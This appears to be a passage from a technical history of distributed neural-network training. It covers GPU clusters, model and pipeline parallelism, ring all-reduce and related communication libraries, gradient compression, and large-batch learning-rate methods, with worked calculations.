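In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues wanted to combine the arithmetic speed of graphics cards with the total memory of a cluster. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) Their cluster had 16 servers with four NVIDIA GTX 680 cards each. Each card had 4 GB of memory and could sustain about 10¹² FLOP/s with well-tuned code.

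Ordinary Ethernet would have been too slow to connect such cards. Suppose the cards use data parallelism, and each holds a full copy of a network with 250 million parameters, or 1 GB. At 6 operations per parameter, one card needs 1.5 milliseconds per image to compute a gradient, or 0.14 seconds for a mini-batch of 96 images. The gradient is also 1 GB, and sending it over Ethernet at 1 Gbit/s takes 8 seconds. The card would be computing less than 2% of the time.

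Coates and colleagues therefore installed InfiniBand, a commercially available network used in scientific computing. It carries up to 56 Gbit/s and delivers small messages within microseconds. At that rate, sending 1 GB takes 0.14 seconds.

This is a big improvement, but the transfer still takes as long as the calculation, and the four cards in a server would have to share one InfiniBand adapter. The team instead used model parallelism, which also allowed networks too large for one card's memory. The cards then exchange small amounts of data very often, so InfiniBand's low latency matters as well as its bandwidth.

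AlexNet had avoided the problem because both its cards were in one machine. According to Coates and colleagues, this approach works only up to 4 or perhaps 8 cards, because beyond that the host computer can't handle the data traffic, power and cooling.

They sent messages using MPI (Message Passing Interface), the standard for exchanging blocks of data between processes in a supercomputer. Each card had its own numbered process. The version of MPI they chose accepts addresses in a card's memory, so the program could request a transfer to a card in another server with a single call, without managing the route.

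### Dense blocks from sparse filters

The network closely followed Le and colleagues' design, with three stacks and separate weights at every position. In the version with 1.8 billion parameters, each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in three colours, or 1,200 of the 120,000 numbers in an image. If each unit's weights form one row of a matrix W, 99% of W is zeros.

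Ordinary matrix routines would spend nearly all their time multiplying by those zeros, and general routines for sparse matrices are slow. The team's first program reached 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than 1,000 billion. The team also could not use the common method of keeping a filter in the card's small fast memory, because a filter in the largest network had 32 × 32 × 18 weights, which take up 74 KB, more than that memory could hold.

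They solved this by changing the network slightly. They grouped the units into blocks of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 that share one patch, instead of giving each unit its own, and shifted the patch by 4 pixels for the next block. The nonzero weights of a block's 128 units are all in the same 1,200 columns of W, so they form a dense 128 × 1,200 matrix. Multiplying this by the 1,200 × 96 matrix of matching pixels from the 96 images gives all the block's outputs.

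Raina and colleagues had also let groups of units share a patch, but their matrix products were too small to use the GPU fully. Coates and colleagues reused the design of a tuned routine for dense matrices, changing only how it looks up rows and columns so that it fetches the right weights and pixels for each block as it runs. On a GTX 680, this reached 885 billion FLOP/s for the forward product, 808 billion for the reconstruction and 702 billion for the weight gradient. A standard dense matrix product of similar size ran at 1,080 billion.

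### A distributed array

Four cards, for example, can divide the work in a 2 × 2 grid. Each card takes a 100 × 100 pixel quarter of every image and computes the units that lie above it. It also stores those units' weights, which never leave the card. The difficulty is at the edges, where a unit's patch extends into another card's quarter.

The missing inputs differ from layer to layer, and a large patch may reach past the neighbouring card to the one beyond. Writing the transfers by hand for each case proved messy, so the team hid them in a data structure called a distributed array. For each array, every card declares an output window, the rectangle it will fill with results, and an input window, the rectangle it must read for the next step. Card A sends card B whatever part of A's output window lies in B's input window, and B does the same for A. Each card puts the values it receives next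 to its own in local memory and then runs the same code as on a single-card system.

In the backward pass, several cards may compute contributions to the error of the same unit near an edge. Their output windows then overlap, and the array adds the overlapping values.

The amounts of data transferred are small compared with a full gradient. If an input window extends 10 pixels beyond a border that is 100 pixels long, the card has to fetch 10 × 100 × 3 values for each of 96 images, or about 1.2 MB. This takes 0.16 milliseconds at InfiniBand's peak rate and 9 milliseconds over gigabit Ethernet. Higher layers have more values at each position, so the cards have to transfer more data for them.

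### Speed and cost

Coates and colleagues timed updates for networks of 185 million to 11.2 billion parameters on 1 to 64 cards. Large networks gained a lot from more cards, but small ones gained little because each card had too little arithmetic to do between exchanges. The largest network's weights take up 45 GB, or 0.7 GB per card when divided among 64. No single card could have run that network, so its comparison with one card is a calculation scaled by the number of parameters.

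They trained the stacks one after another. In the largest network, an update of the third stack on 96 images took just under 0.6 seconds. One pass through the 10 million training images takes about 104,000 updates, or 17 hours. Two passes each for the second and third stacks take 68 hours, and the first stack trains quickly, so their total is roughly three days.

Three servers with 12 graphics cards in total were enough to train networks with a billion parameters in a couple of days, a scale for which Google had used 1,000 machines. Faster chips cannot explain the difference in the number of machines. In Intel's 2010 tests, four CPU cores multiplied matrices at 94 billion FLOP/s. At that rate, Google's 16,000 cores would manage about 376 trillion FLOP/s, some 30 times what the 12 graphics cards could do. This is only a rough estimate because the processors differ, but DistBelief must have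 left most of its capacity unused. Its poor speed-up on 81 machines also suggests this, and some cores in each machine only read data or sent messages. The two runs also did different work, since Le and colleagues trained all the layers jointly.

Press coverage emphasized the price. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear*, citing Wired, put Google's equipment at around $1 million and the Stanford system at around $20,000. It also stated that the $20,000 system had trained the network with 11 billion parameters. That is hardly possible, because SlashGear's *NVIDIA GPU neural network makes Google's cat-spotter look dumb* gives the price of a GTX 680 as more than $400, so the 64 cards alone would have cost over $25,000. The $20,000 figure makes more sense for the three-server version, whose 12 cards cost about $5,000.

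### A bigger network with worse results

Coates and colleagues repeated the search for units that respond to faces, bodies and cats. To make their scores comparable with Google's, they weighted their test images so that always answering "no" would again score about 65%.

| Best single unit for | Le and colleagues, about 1 billion parameters | Coates and colleagues, 1.8 billion | Coates and colleagues, 11.2 billion |
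|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The network with six times as many parameters did worse on all three. The face test used about 61,000 images, so a different random sample of images would change that score by only a few tenths of a point. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because the comparison involves only one network of each size. The larger network also had differently shaped filters in its upper stacks, so the two networks differed in more than size.

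This result contradicted what people expected at the time, including Ng. He had said a year earlier, in an interview in WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats* (2012), that "the bigger you can run these models, the better they perform". NVIDIA's *Researchers Deploy GPUs to Build World's Largest Artificial Neural Network* (2013), a press release about the Stanford system that came out the day after the paper with this result, still said that a bigger network was likely to be more accurate.

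Coates and colleagues reported that more tuning improved the scores slightly, and thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Chilimbi and colleagues blamed the lack of data parallelism. Large networks need a lot of data, and a system whose cards all work on the same 96 images cannot process enough of it in a reasonable time. The larger network was trained on the same 10 million images as the smaller one, which fits this explanation.

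The training objective probably mattered too. It did not directly reward detecting faces, so a network could get better at reconstructing images without any single unit becoming more selective. When Chilimbi and colleagues trained on labelled images, their accuracy rose from 24% with 1.1 billion connections to 29.8% with 2 billion. I would not treat the 2013 result as evidence against large networks in general, but it does show that hardware could improve faster than the data and methods needed to make use of it.

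### Model parallelism returns

Over the next few years most groups relied on data parallelism. Google replaced DistBelief with TensorFlow, which followed the older system's design, according to *TensorFlow Doing HPC* (2019). Model parallelism became important again late in 2018, when researchers wanted to train Transformers (networks used mainly for text) that were too large for a single chip.

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) treated data and model parallelism as two cases of splitting a network's arrays along their dimensions. Data parallelism splits them along the batch dimension, which indexes the training examples, while model parallelism splits them along other dimensions, such as the units in a hidden layer. The programmer can name any dimension and choose how to divide it over a grid of processors, and the software adds the communication needed between processors.

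They illustrate the benefit with two successive layers. Let the batch have b examples, the input and output have d units each, and the hidden layer between them have h units. The processors form a grid of r rows and c columns, which divide the batch r ways and the hidden units c ways. The number of values that each processor has to sum with others is then:

- data parallelism alone: 2dh
- model parallelism alone: 2bd
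- both together: 2bd/r + 2dh/c

With d = 1,024, a hidden layer of 262,144 units, a batch of 65,536 words and 512 processors in a 16 × 32 grid, data parallelism requires 537 million values per processor, model parallelism 134 million, and the combination 25 million. Shazeer and colleagues used a grid of this size, made up of Google's TPU chips for neural networks, to train a language model with 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours. Their largest models ran at more than half of the chips' peak speed. This time, greater size did improve performance, with record results on a translation task and a language modelling task.

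Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, cut the network between layers instead. The first chip holds the first few layers, the second chip the next few, and so on. Done naively, this leaves all chips but one idle, because each has to wait for the output of the one before. GPipe splits every mini-batch into M smaller micro-batches and feeds them through one after another, as on an assembly line. The chips are idle only while the line fills up and empties. With K chips, the idle share of the time is

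(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

Four chips would be idle 75% of the time if the batch were processed whole, and 16% of the time if it were split into 16 micro-batches. In tests on a Transformer with 32 micro-batches, going from two chips to eight made training 3.5 times faster. GPipe adds up the gradients from all the micro-batches before it changes any parameter, so none of them are stale.

The chips exchange only the values at the boundaries between them, so the method depends far less on a fast network than the Stanford system did. Even with a relatively slow link between graphics cards in one machine, going from two cards to eight made training 3.3 times faster. To save memory, each chip stores only the values at its boundary and recomputes the rest in the backward pass. Huang and colleagues could fit a Transformer with 83.9 billion parameters on 128 chip partitions this way. The largest one they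 trained for translation had 6 billion parameters and covered 103 languages. It did better than separate, smaller networks for individual language pairs, although the gains from adding parameters shrank beyond 1.3 billion.

Large training runs now combine these methods, and the trade-offs are still the same. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes NVIDIA software that divides both the parameters and the outputs of each layer among the chips and can gather either just before use. The software ran a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ per GPU. In a test on up to 1,024 GPUs, it was 27% to 31% faster than a well-tuned combination of methods that included a pipeline.

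## Combining gradients from many processors

DistBelief and Project Adam allowed stale gradients so that no copy of the network had to wait for the others. Synchronous data parallelism avoids stale gradients by updating parameters only after every processor has the sum of all the gradients. All-reduce, which was already a standard MPI operation, adds up lists of numbers from many processors and gives each processor the total.

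The next update cannot start until the all-reduce has finished, and a run may need tens of thousands of updates or more. The speed of the all-reduce therefore largely determines how many processors a run can use.

### Servers and trees

The simplest method is to send every gradient to one machine, which adds them up and sends the sum back. Suppose there are p workers, the gradient takes up M bytes, and each machine can send and receive B bytes per second. Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues (2015), in *FireCaffe*, give the minimum time for the exchange as

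time = p × M / B

Doubling the number of workers doubles the communication time. If the mini-batch stays the same size, it also halves the work each worker does between exchanges, so communication soon takes longer than the arithmetic. Fast graphics cards made this imbalance worse. Seide, Fu and colleagues calculated in *On Parallelizability of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Speech DNNs* that, for a speech network with 46 million parameters and mini-batches of 1,024, data parallelism was not worthwhile even with two GPUs.

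Google and Microsoft had spread the load by dividing their parameter servers among many machines, but every worker then exchanges data with every server at once. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) note in *Horovod* that this can saturate the network, and that users have to find the right ratio of servers to workers themselves.

FireCaffe, a program for training on GPU clusters, adds the gradients in a tree. Each machine receives the gradients of two others, adds them to its own and passes the sum up the tree, and the total is then sent back down. The number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, p. Iandola and colleagues give the communication time as 2 × log₂(p) × M / B, where M is the size of the gradients and B is the bandwidth.

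"FireCaffe" reports tests of a training program on Titan, a supercomputer with one GPU in each server. An image network called GoogLeNet trained in 10.5 hours on 128 GPUs, compared with 21 days on one, and reached the same accuracy. The paper calls this 47-fold speed-up near-linear, which is generous, since it is only 37% of the ideal 128-fold speed-up. On 32 GPUs the speed-up was 20-fold, or 63% of the ideal.

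### Ring all-reduce

Arranging the processors in a ring eliminates the central machine. *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* (Patarasuk and Yuan, 2009) describes the method for N processors, each of which sends only to the next processor in the ring and receives only from the previous one.

In a ring of four processors, A sends to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Each processor divides its gradient into four equal segments. In the first round, A sends its segment 1 to B, B sends its segment 2 to C, C sends its segment 3 to D, and D sends its segment 4 to A, all at the same time. Each processor adds the values it receives to its own values for that segment, then passes on the sum in the next round. The table shows the running total for each segment.

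| After round | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has A+B | C has B+C | D has C+D | A has D+A |
| 2 | C has A+B+C | D has B+C+D | A has C+D+A | B has D+A+B |
| 3 | D has the full sum | A has the full sum | B has the full sum | C has the full sum |

After three rounds, each processor holds the finished sum for a different quarter of the gradient. This half of the algorithm is called reduce-scatter. In the second half, called all-gather, the processors pass the finished quarters around the ring for three more rounds, and each processor replaces its old values with the ones it receives instead of adding them. All four processors then have the whole sum.

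Each processor has now sent six segments, each a quarter of the gradient, or 1.5 times the gradient's size. With N processors there are 2(N − 1) rounds and each segment is 1/N of the gradient, so each processor sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × M bytes

For a gradient of size M, each of N processors sends 2M(N − 1)/N, which is 1.5M for 4 processors, 1.98M for 128, and always less than 2M. Patarasuk and Yuan prove that no algorithm can do better without compressing the data. For each number in the gradient, the processors need at least N − 1 messages to combine their values and N − 1 more to distribute the result. If they share these 2(N − 1) messages equally, each sends 2(N − 1)/N messages per number.

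The butterfly, the standard all-reduce of the time, reached this minimum before the ring did and takes far fewer rounds, because processors exchange large pieces with distant partners first. In real clusters, however, several of these exchanges often have to share a cable. A ring can avoid this if its neighbours are also neighbours in the network. On a cluster with 128 processors, Patarasuk and Yuan found the butterfly faster for small arrays and the ring faster above 256 KB. The gradients of image networks were hundreds or thousands of times larger than that.

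The main weakness of the ring is delay. Every round has a fixed start-up time, however little data it moves, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to N. Rounding is a smaller problem. The sum for segment 1 starts with A and the sum for segment 2 with B, so the additions happen in a different order, which can change the last digits. All processors still end up with identical numbers, so their copies of the network stay the same.

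### A worked example

AlexNet's gradient takes up 249 MB. Suppose each processor can send and receive 7 GB/s, the peak rate of the InfiniBand adapters in the Stanford cluster, and each round of the ring adds a delay of 10 microseconds. The formulas then give these times for one exchange, in milliseconds:

| Processors | Central server | Tree | Ring, transfer | Ring, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 142 | 142 | 53 | 0.06 |
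| 32 | 1,140 | 356 | 69 | 0.6 |
| 128 | 4,550 | 498 | 71 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 36,400 | 711 | 71 | 20 |

By Iandola and colleagues' count, training AlexNet on 1,024 images takes 7.0 × 10¹² FLOP. If 128 cards share this and each sustains 10¹² FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes 55 milliseconds. The cards would then spend about 1% of their time computing if they combined gradients through a central server, 10% if they used a tree and 43% if they used a ring.

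GoogLeNet needs more arithmetic (9.7 × 10¹² FLOP) and has a gradient of only 54 MB. With a ring, the same 128 cards would compute for 76 milliseconds and communicate for 18, so they would spend 81% of the time computing. Iandola and colleagues chose networks with few parameters to reduce communication in this way. But the ratio of arithmetic to gradient size matters more than the number of parameters. VGG-19, which they passed over, has a gradient of 575 MB but takes 120 × 10¹² FLOP, so by this calculation the cards would spend slightly more of their time computing than with GoogLeNet.

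### From supercomputing to Baidu and Uber

All-reduce had long been important in scientific computing. Rolf Rabenseifner, of the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, reported that programs on the centre's Cray spent 37% of their MPI time on it. He had also proposed splitting the operation into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, an idea that Patarasuk and Yuan combined with two other existing ones.

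People who knew both fields brought the ring from high-performance computing to neural networks. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Stanford cluster, went to the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Bryan Catanzaro joined them there from NVIDIA. Catanzaro told The Next Platform that their approach was "extreme HPC". *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes the speech recognizer they built for English and Mandarin and the system that trained it.

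Baidu's team used synchronous training, usually on 8 or 16 GPUs, and wrote its own ring all-reduce. In one pass through the English data on 8 GPUs, all-reduce took a total of 48,882 seconds with OpenMPI, a standard MPI library, and 2,471 seconds with Baidu's version. On 128 GPUs, the times were 1,602 and 423 seconds.

By the formulas above, replacing a tree with a ring would give only a 3.4-fold gain, so the ring can't account for all of the 20-fold gain on 8 GPUs. Baidu's code also avoided unnecessary copies between GPU and CPU memory, which probably helped more, since the gain was largest when all the GPUs were in one machine. Overall training became 2.5 times faster, so communication must have taken up at least 60% of the GPUs' time with OpenMPI.

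A machine with 8 GPUs sustained 24 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 45% of its peak. Doubling the number of GPUs roughly halved the time for one pass through the data, but the team also doubled the mini-batch in this test. They rarely used more than 16 GPUs in practice because larger mini-batches gave worse results.

The team also preferred synchronous training because it made bugs easier to detect. Two identical synchronous runs give identical results, so an unexplained difference usually means there is a serious bug. Asynchronous runs can differ without a bug because the result depends on which gradient arrives first.

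NVIDIA made the method available to others through NCCL (NVIDIA Collective Communications Library). NVIDIA's *Fast Multi-GPU collectives with NCCL* introduced the first version in April 2016. It worked within a single machine and arranged the ring to suit the machine's wiring. The second version could connect several machines. Baidu published its own code in 2017 and reported a 31-fold speed-up on 40 GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017).

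Sergeev and Del Balso at Uber found that TensorFlow's standard parameter servers wasted about half the capacity of 128 GPUs. They turned Baidu's draft code for TensorFlow into a separate package called Horovod and replaced its ring implementation with NCCL's. On two image networks, 128 GPUs then reached 88% of their ideal speed over ordinary 25 Gbit/s Ethernet. Network cards that write directly into another machine's memory increased training speed by only 3 to 4% on those networks, but by 30% on VGG-16, which has many more parameters.

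Horovod was also easy to use. A program written for one GPU needed only a few new lines, and users no longer had to set up servers. This ease of use probably helped spread synchronous training beyond specialist teams as much as Horovod's speed did.

### Sending less, and sending it earlier

The lower bound on communication assumes uncompressed data, but some groups were already compressing gradients before the ring became common. Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, reduced each gradient value from 32 bits to one. Discarding the rounding error would ruin training, so each processor stores it and adds it to the next gradient before rounding again.

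Suppose the gradient for one parameter is 0.3 at every update, and each bit can only represent +1 or −1. The processor first sends +1, which is 0.7 too much. At the next update it subtracts that excess, rounds 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to −1, and sends −1, which is 0.6 too little. Then it rounds 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and sends +1. After nine updates it has sent +1 six times and −1 three times, for a total of 3, close to the true total of 2.7. Without this error feedback it would have sent +1 every time, for a total of 9.

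With 1-bit gradients, the speech network with 46 million parameters trained 3.6 times faster on 8 GPUs than on one, or 6.3 times faster with larger mini-batches. Seide and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy from the rounding. A network with 160 million parameters trained 10 times faster on 40 GPUs, with a small loss of accuracy. Iandola and colleagues, citing a talk by Jeffrey Dean, report that Google often compressed gradients less, to 16-bit numbers.

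*One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) describes a way to avoid sending most of the gradient. In networks like AlexNet, the convolutional layers do 90 to 95% of the computation but hold only about 5% of the parameters, while the fully connected layers do little of the computation but hold most of the parameters. Krizhevsky therefore used data parallelism for the convolutional layers and model parallelism for the fully connected ones.

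Each GPU runs the convolutional layers on its own 128 images. The GPUs then take turns sending their results to all the others, and each GPU computes its own slice of the fully connected layers for those 128 images. While they work on one group of images, the next GPU sends its results, so most of this traffic adds no time. In the backward pass, the error values return to the GPU that holds the images. Only the gradients of the convolutional layers need an all-reduce, a step Krizhevsky considered hard to implement badly. These layers hold 5% of AlexNet's parameters, so their gradients take up about 12 MB, compared with 249 MB for the whole network.

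On 8 GPUs in one machine, training time fell from 98 hours to 16, while the share of wrong first guesses rose from 42.3% to 42.9%. Iandola and colleagues put the loss of accuracy from using several GPUs at 1.8 percentage points, but they compared the 8-GPU result with a single-GPU run of a different program. Compared with the same program's single-GPU run, the loss is about half a point. The method suits networks with this lopsided shape, which GoogLeNet no longer had.

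Overlapping communication with computation works for almost any network, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the GPU is still working back through the earlier ones. Baidu's processes therefore exchanged gradients during the backward pass. AlexNet is well suited to this because nearly all its parameters are in the last layers. In the example with 128 cards, the backward pass takes about 37 of the 55 milliseconds of arithmetic. Running the exchange alongside it cuts the time for one update from 128 milliseconds to about 91, and raises the share of time the cards are busy from 43% to 60%.

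Sending each layer's gradient separately adds delay, however, because every all-reduce goes through all 2(N − 1) rounds. With 128 processors and a delay of 10 microseconds per round, the delays in 100 small exchanges would add up to a quarter of a second. Horovod therefore collects small gradients in a buffer, by default 64 MB, and sends them together. This made training models with many layers up to 65% faster on a slow network. A larger buffer reduces the number of delays but makes the exchange start later, so the best size depends on the network.

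The speed-ups in these reports vary widely:

| Source | GPUs | Speed-up | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky | 8 | 6.2× | 77% |
| Seide and colleagues, 46 million parameters | 8 | 6.3× | 79% |
| Seide and colleagues, 160 million parameters | 40 | 10× | 25% |
| Iandola and colleagues, GoogLeNet | 128 | 47× | 37% |
| insideHPC, on Baidu | 40 | 31× | 78% |
| Sergeev and Del Balso | 128 | about 113× | 88% |

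The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Sergeev and Del Balso counted images per second, whereas Iandola and colleagues measured the time to reach a given accuracy with the mini-batch held at 1,024 images. With only 8 images per GPU, there is little computation to overlap with communication.

### Waiting for the slowest machine

Synchronous training also makes every update wait for the slowest processor, a delay that faster connections between processors do not remove. Chen and colleagues measured this at Google with 100 workers training an image network. In 80% of updates, the 98th gradient arrived within 2 seconds, but the 100th did so in only 30%. In the worst case, the last gradient took 310 seconds. Failing hardware or other jobs on the same machine can cause such delays.

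Their remedy was to use a few more workers than each update needs. With 100 workers, the parameter servers can update as soon as 96 gradients have arrived and discard the last four. Discarding more would make each update faster, but updates based on fewer gradients are noisier, so training needs more of them. It took 137,500 updates with 50 gradients per update and 76,200 with 100. They estimated that using 96 of 100 gradients was the best compromise.

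They then compared this method with asynchronous training on ImageNet. Synchronous training was about 0.5 percentage points more accurate. It finished 3 hours later with 53 workers, but 6 hours earlier with 106 and 18 hours earlier with 212. This fits the staleness they had measured, which gets worse as workers are added. On a network that generates images, asynchronous training with 8 or 16 workers did worse than training with a single worker.

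The result removed the main argument for asynchronous updates, which was that waiting would be too slow on a large cluster. But it does not apply directly to ring all-reduce, because Chen and colleagues used parameter servers, which can ignore a late gradient. In a ring, every processor has to pass on the sums of all the others, so one slow processor delays the rest.

### A hundred thousand GPUs

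Large training runs still depend on these operations. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) puts their number at hundreds per update and describes how NCCL divides each one into several channels that run rings or trees in parallel. One common arrangement places the parameter update between the two halves of the ring algorithm. After the reduce-scatter, each GPU holds the finished gradient for its share of the parameters and updates only those. The all-gather then distributes the new parameters instead of the gradients.

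A single ring of 100,000 GPUs would be impractical because it would need about 200,000 rounds. At 10 microseconds each, these would take 2 seconds even if there were no data to move. Delays also grow with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Meta built for its Llama 4 models, in which a cluster extends over several buildings. The delay for a message to another rack in the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack. It is 15 times as long to another zone and 30 times as long to another building.

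Other algorithms need fewer rounds. *Herring*, a paper from Amazon, mentions a double-tree method from NVIDIA whose number of steps grows only logarithmically with the number of GPUs. *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (2024) gives a reduce-scatter that sends the minimum amount of data in ⌈log₂ p⌉ rounds for any number of processors p. For 100,000 processors, it needs 17 rounds, compared with 99,999 for a ring. But some of its messages go to distant processors, so they can again compete for the same links.

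Bandwidth is also limited between distant parts of the cluster. In Meta's network, the links between zones and buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic that the GPUs could send at full speed. For Llama 3, the figure between zones was about 14%. Engineers therefore keep the most frequent exchanges, which come from model parallelism within a layer, on the fastest local connections. According to Si and colleagues, GPUs often have to wait for these exchanges, but the large gradient exchanges of data parallelism mostly happen while the GPUs do other work.

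Even when communication runs in the background, NCCL uses some of the GPU's cores to move and add data, which leaves fewer for training. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025), from a group that operates GPU clusters in China, lists this among NCCL's main limitations in practice. Moving part of the work to CPU threads and the GPU's copy engines raised training speed by up to 5.3%. Meta's software, which also reduces the load on the cores, shortened each training step by up to 12%. These gains are much smaller than Baidu's factor of 2.5, but on 100,000 GPUs a 5% gain is equivalent to adding 5,000 GPUs.

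At this size, failures and start-up take up a growing share of the effort. A broken link can stop a synchronous run and force an expensive restart. Setting up the connections takes so long that Meta rewrote that step, making it up to 11 times faster on 96,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues also built a fault-tolerant all-reduce, so the remaining GPUs do not hang when some drop out.

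## Batch size as the limit on parallel training

Even if combining gradients took no time, the training procedure would still limit data parallelism. A GPU needs enough examples per update to stay busy, so adding GPUs usually means enlarging the mini-batch. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports that 1,024 GPUs achieved 99.2% of their ideal speedup over a single 8-GPU machine with 64 images per GPU, but 87.9% with 32.

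The usual test case was ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. This takes 450,000 updates with batches of 256 images, but only about 14,000 with batches of 8,192, which give 256 GPUs 32 images each. The 256 GPUs save time only if each large-batch update achieves as much as 32 small-batch updates.

Larger batches allow longer steps, but only up to a point. When a mini-batch has a handful of examples, its estimate of the true gradient (the one computed from all the data) is mostly noise, and doubling the batch improves the estimate enough to justify a step twice as long. With a hundred thousand examples, the estimate may already be nearly exact, so another doubling doubles the arithmetic but barely changes the step. Even an exact gradient gives only the slope at the current parameters, and a long enough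 step reaches parameters where the slope is different.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook applied a rule that Krizhevsky had used earlier. When the batch size is multiplied by k, the learning rate is multiplied by k too. One large step should then cover the same distance as k small ones, as long as the gradient would have stayed about the same during those k steps.

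The one-parameter example used for stale gradients, with error w²/2 and gradient w, also shows when this works. The table compares ten small steps with one step at ten times the learning rate, both starting from w = 1.

| Learning rate of the small steps | w after ten small steps | w after one large step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | −2 |

In the first row the gradient hardly changes over ten steps, so using only its initial value for the large step makes little difference. In the last row the small steps nearly reach the minimum at 0, while the large one overshoots it and ends up further away than it started. The next large step would take w to 4.

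Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size also keeps the noise the same. Ten small steps with independent random errors add up to an error √10 times as large as that of one step. A batch ten times as large has a gradient error 1/√10 as large, and the tenfold learning rate multiplies it by 10, so the total error is again √10 times that of one small step. Another rule multiplies the learning rate by √k when the batch is k times as large. That keeps the noise of a single update constant, but the step is too short to replace k small ones.

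When Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with batches of 256, it misclassified 23.60% of the test images. With batches of 8,192, the error rate was 23.74% when they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, 26.22% when they raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and 41.67% when they left it unchanged.

The linear rule fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly. Applying it from the first update gave an error of 24.84%. Keeping the learning rate at its old value for five passes and then jumping to the new one raised the error to 25.88%. A gradual warm-up, which raised the rate a little at every update over the first five passes, kept the error about the same for all batches from 64 to 8,192 images. The error rose to 24.79% at 16,384, and training diverged above 65,536. Using a data set with five times as many images did not noticeably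 change the limit.

### Whether large batches make worse networks

A year earlier, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2016) had reported that networks trained with large batches were up to 5 percentage points less accurate on new examples than those trained with small batches. The gap remained even when training continued until the error on the training data stopped falling. The paper linked the gap to sharp minima, where the error is low but rises steeply if the parameters change slightly. On this account, the noise of small batches moves a network out of sharp minima until it settles in a flatter one, but large batches have too little noise to do this. If that were right, faster connections between machines and better all-reduce code would not close the gap.

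Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the gap in test performance between small and large batches to the number of updates. Large batches mean fewer updates in the same number of passes through the data, and the gap closed when they adapted the training schedule. Goyal and colleagues found that their small-batch and large-batch runs followed nearly the same training curve after the warm-up and ended with the same test error. When the large-batch run did worse, its training error was also higher, which suggests a problem with optimization rather than generalization. Their small-batch and large-batch networks also worked equally well as starting points for object detection on a different set of photographs.

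Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google gave the most thorough reply in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They point out that Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size. The networks in that study also used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread over the batch. If Keskar and colleagues computed these statistics over the full batch, the larger batch also changed the training objective. Goyal and colleagues always computed them over 32 images. In Keskar and colleagues' own experiments, artificially varying the training images had already removed the gap.

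Shallue and colleagues also trace the disagreement among earlier papers to how each limited training. Small batches do better when every run processes the same number of examples, because they make more updates, while large batches do better when every run makes the same number of updates, because they process more data. They found no evidence that large batches inherently produce worse networks, but the noise of small batches does seem to protect against overfitting. At batch sizes above 16,384 images, their ResNet-50 reached its target only with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the right answer. Label smoothing improved large-batch accuracy by up to one percentage point and made no difference at small batches.

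### A learning rate for each layer

Using one learning rate for the whole network became a problem at batch sizes above 8,192 images. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) compared the size of each layer's weights with the size of its gradient, measuring both as the square root of the sum of squares. In a network of AlexNet's shape, the ratio of weights to gradient was 5.76 for the first convolutional layer and 1,345 for one of the fully connected layers. A learning rate of 0.576 would therefore change the convolutional layer's weights by 10% in one update and the fully connected layer's by 0.04%.

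Their method, LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), gives every layer its own rate:

layer's learning rate = global rate × constant × (size of weights ÷ size of gradient)

Each update then changes every layer by the same fraction of its size, however large its gradient is. An optimizer called LAMB later applied this principle to Transformers, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026).

Jia and colleagues tested LARS on ResNet-50 with batches of 65,536. LARS raised accuracy from 60.6% to 71.9%, more than 3 points short of their 75.3% target. They reached 76.2% by also exempting the batch-normalization parameters from weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every update. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the accuracy without LARS as 73.2%, a figure they also quote from another team's run, so the size of the improvement from LARS is uncertain.

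### ImageNet in minutes

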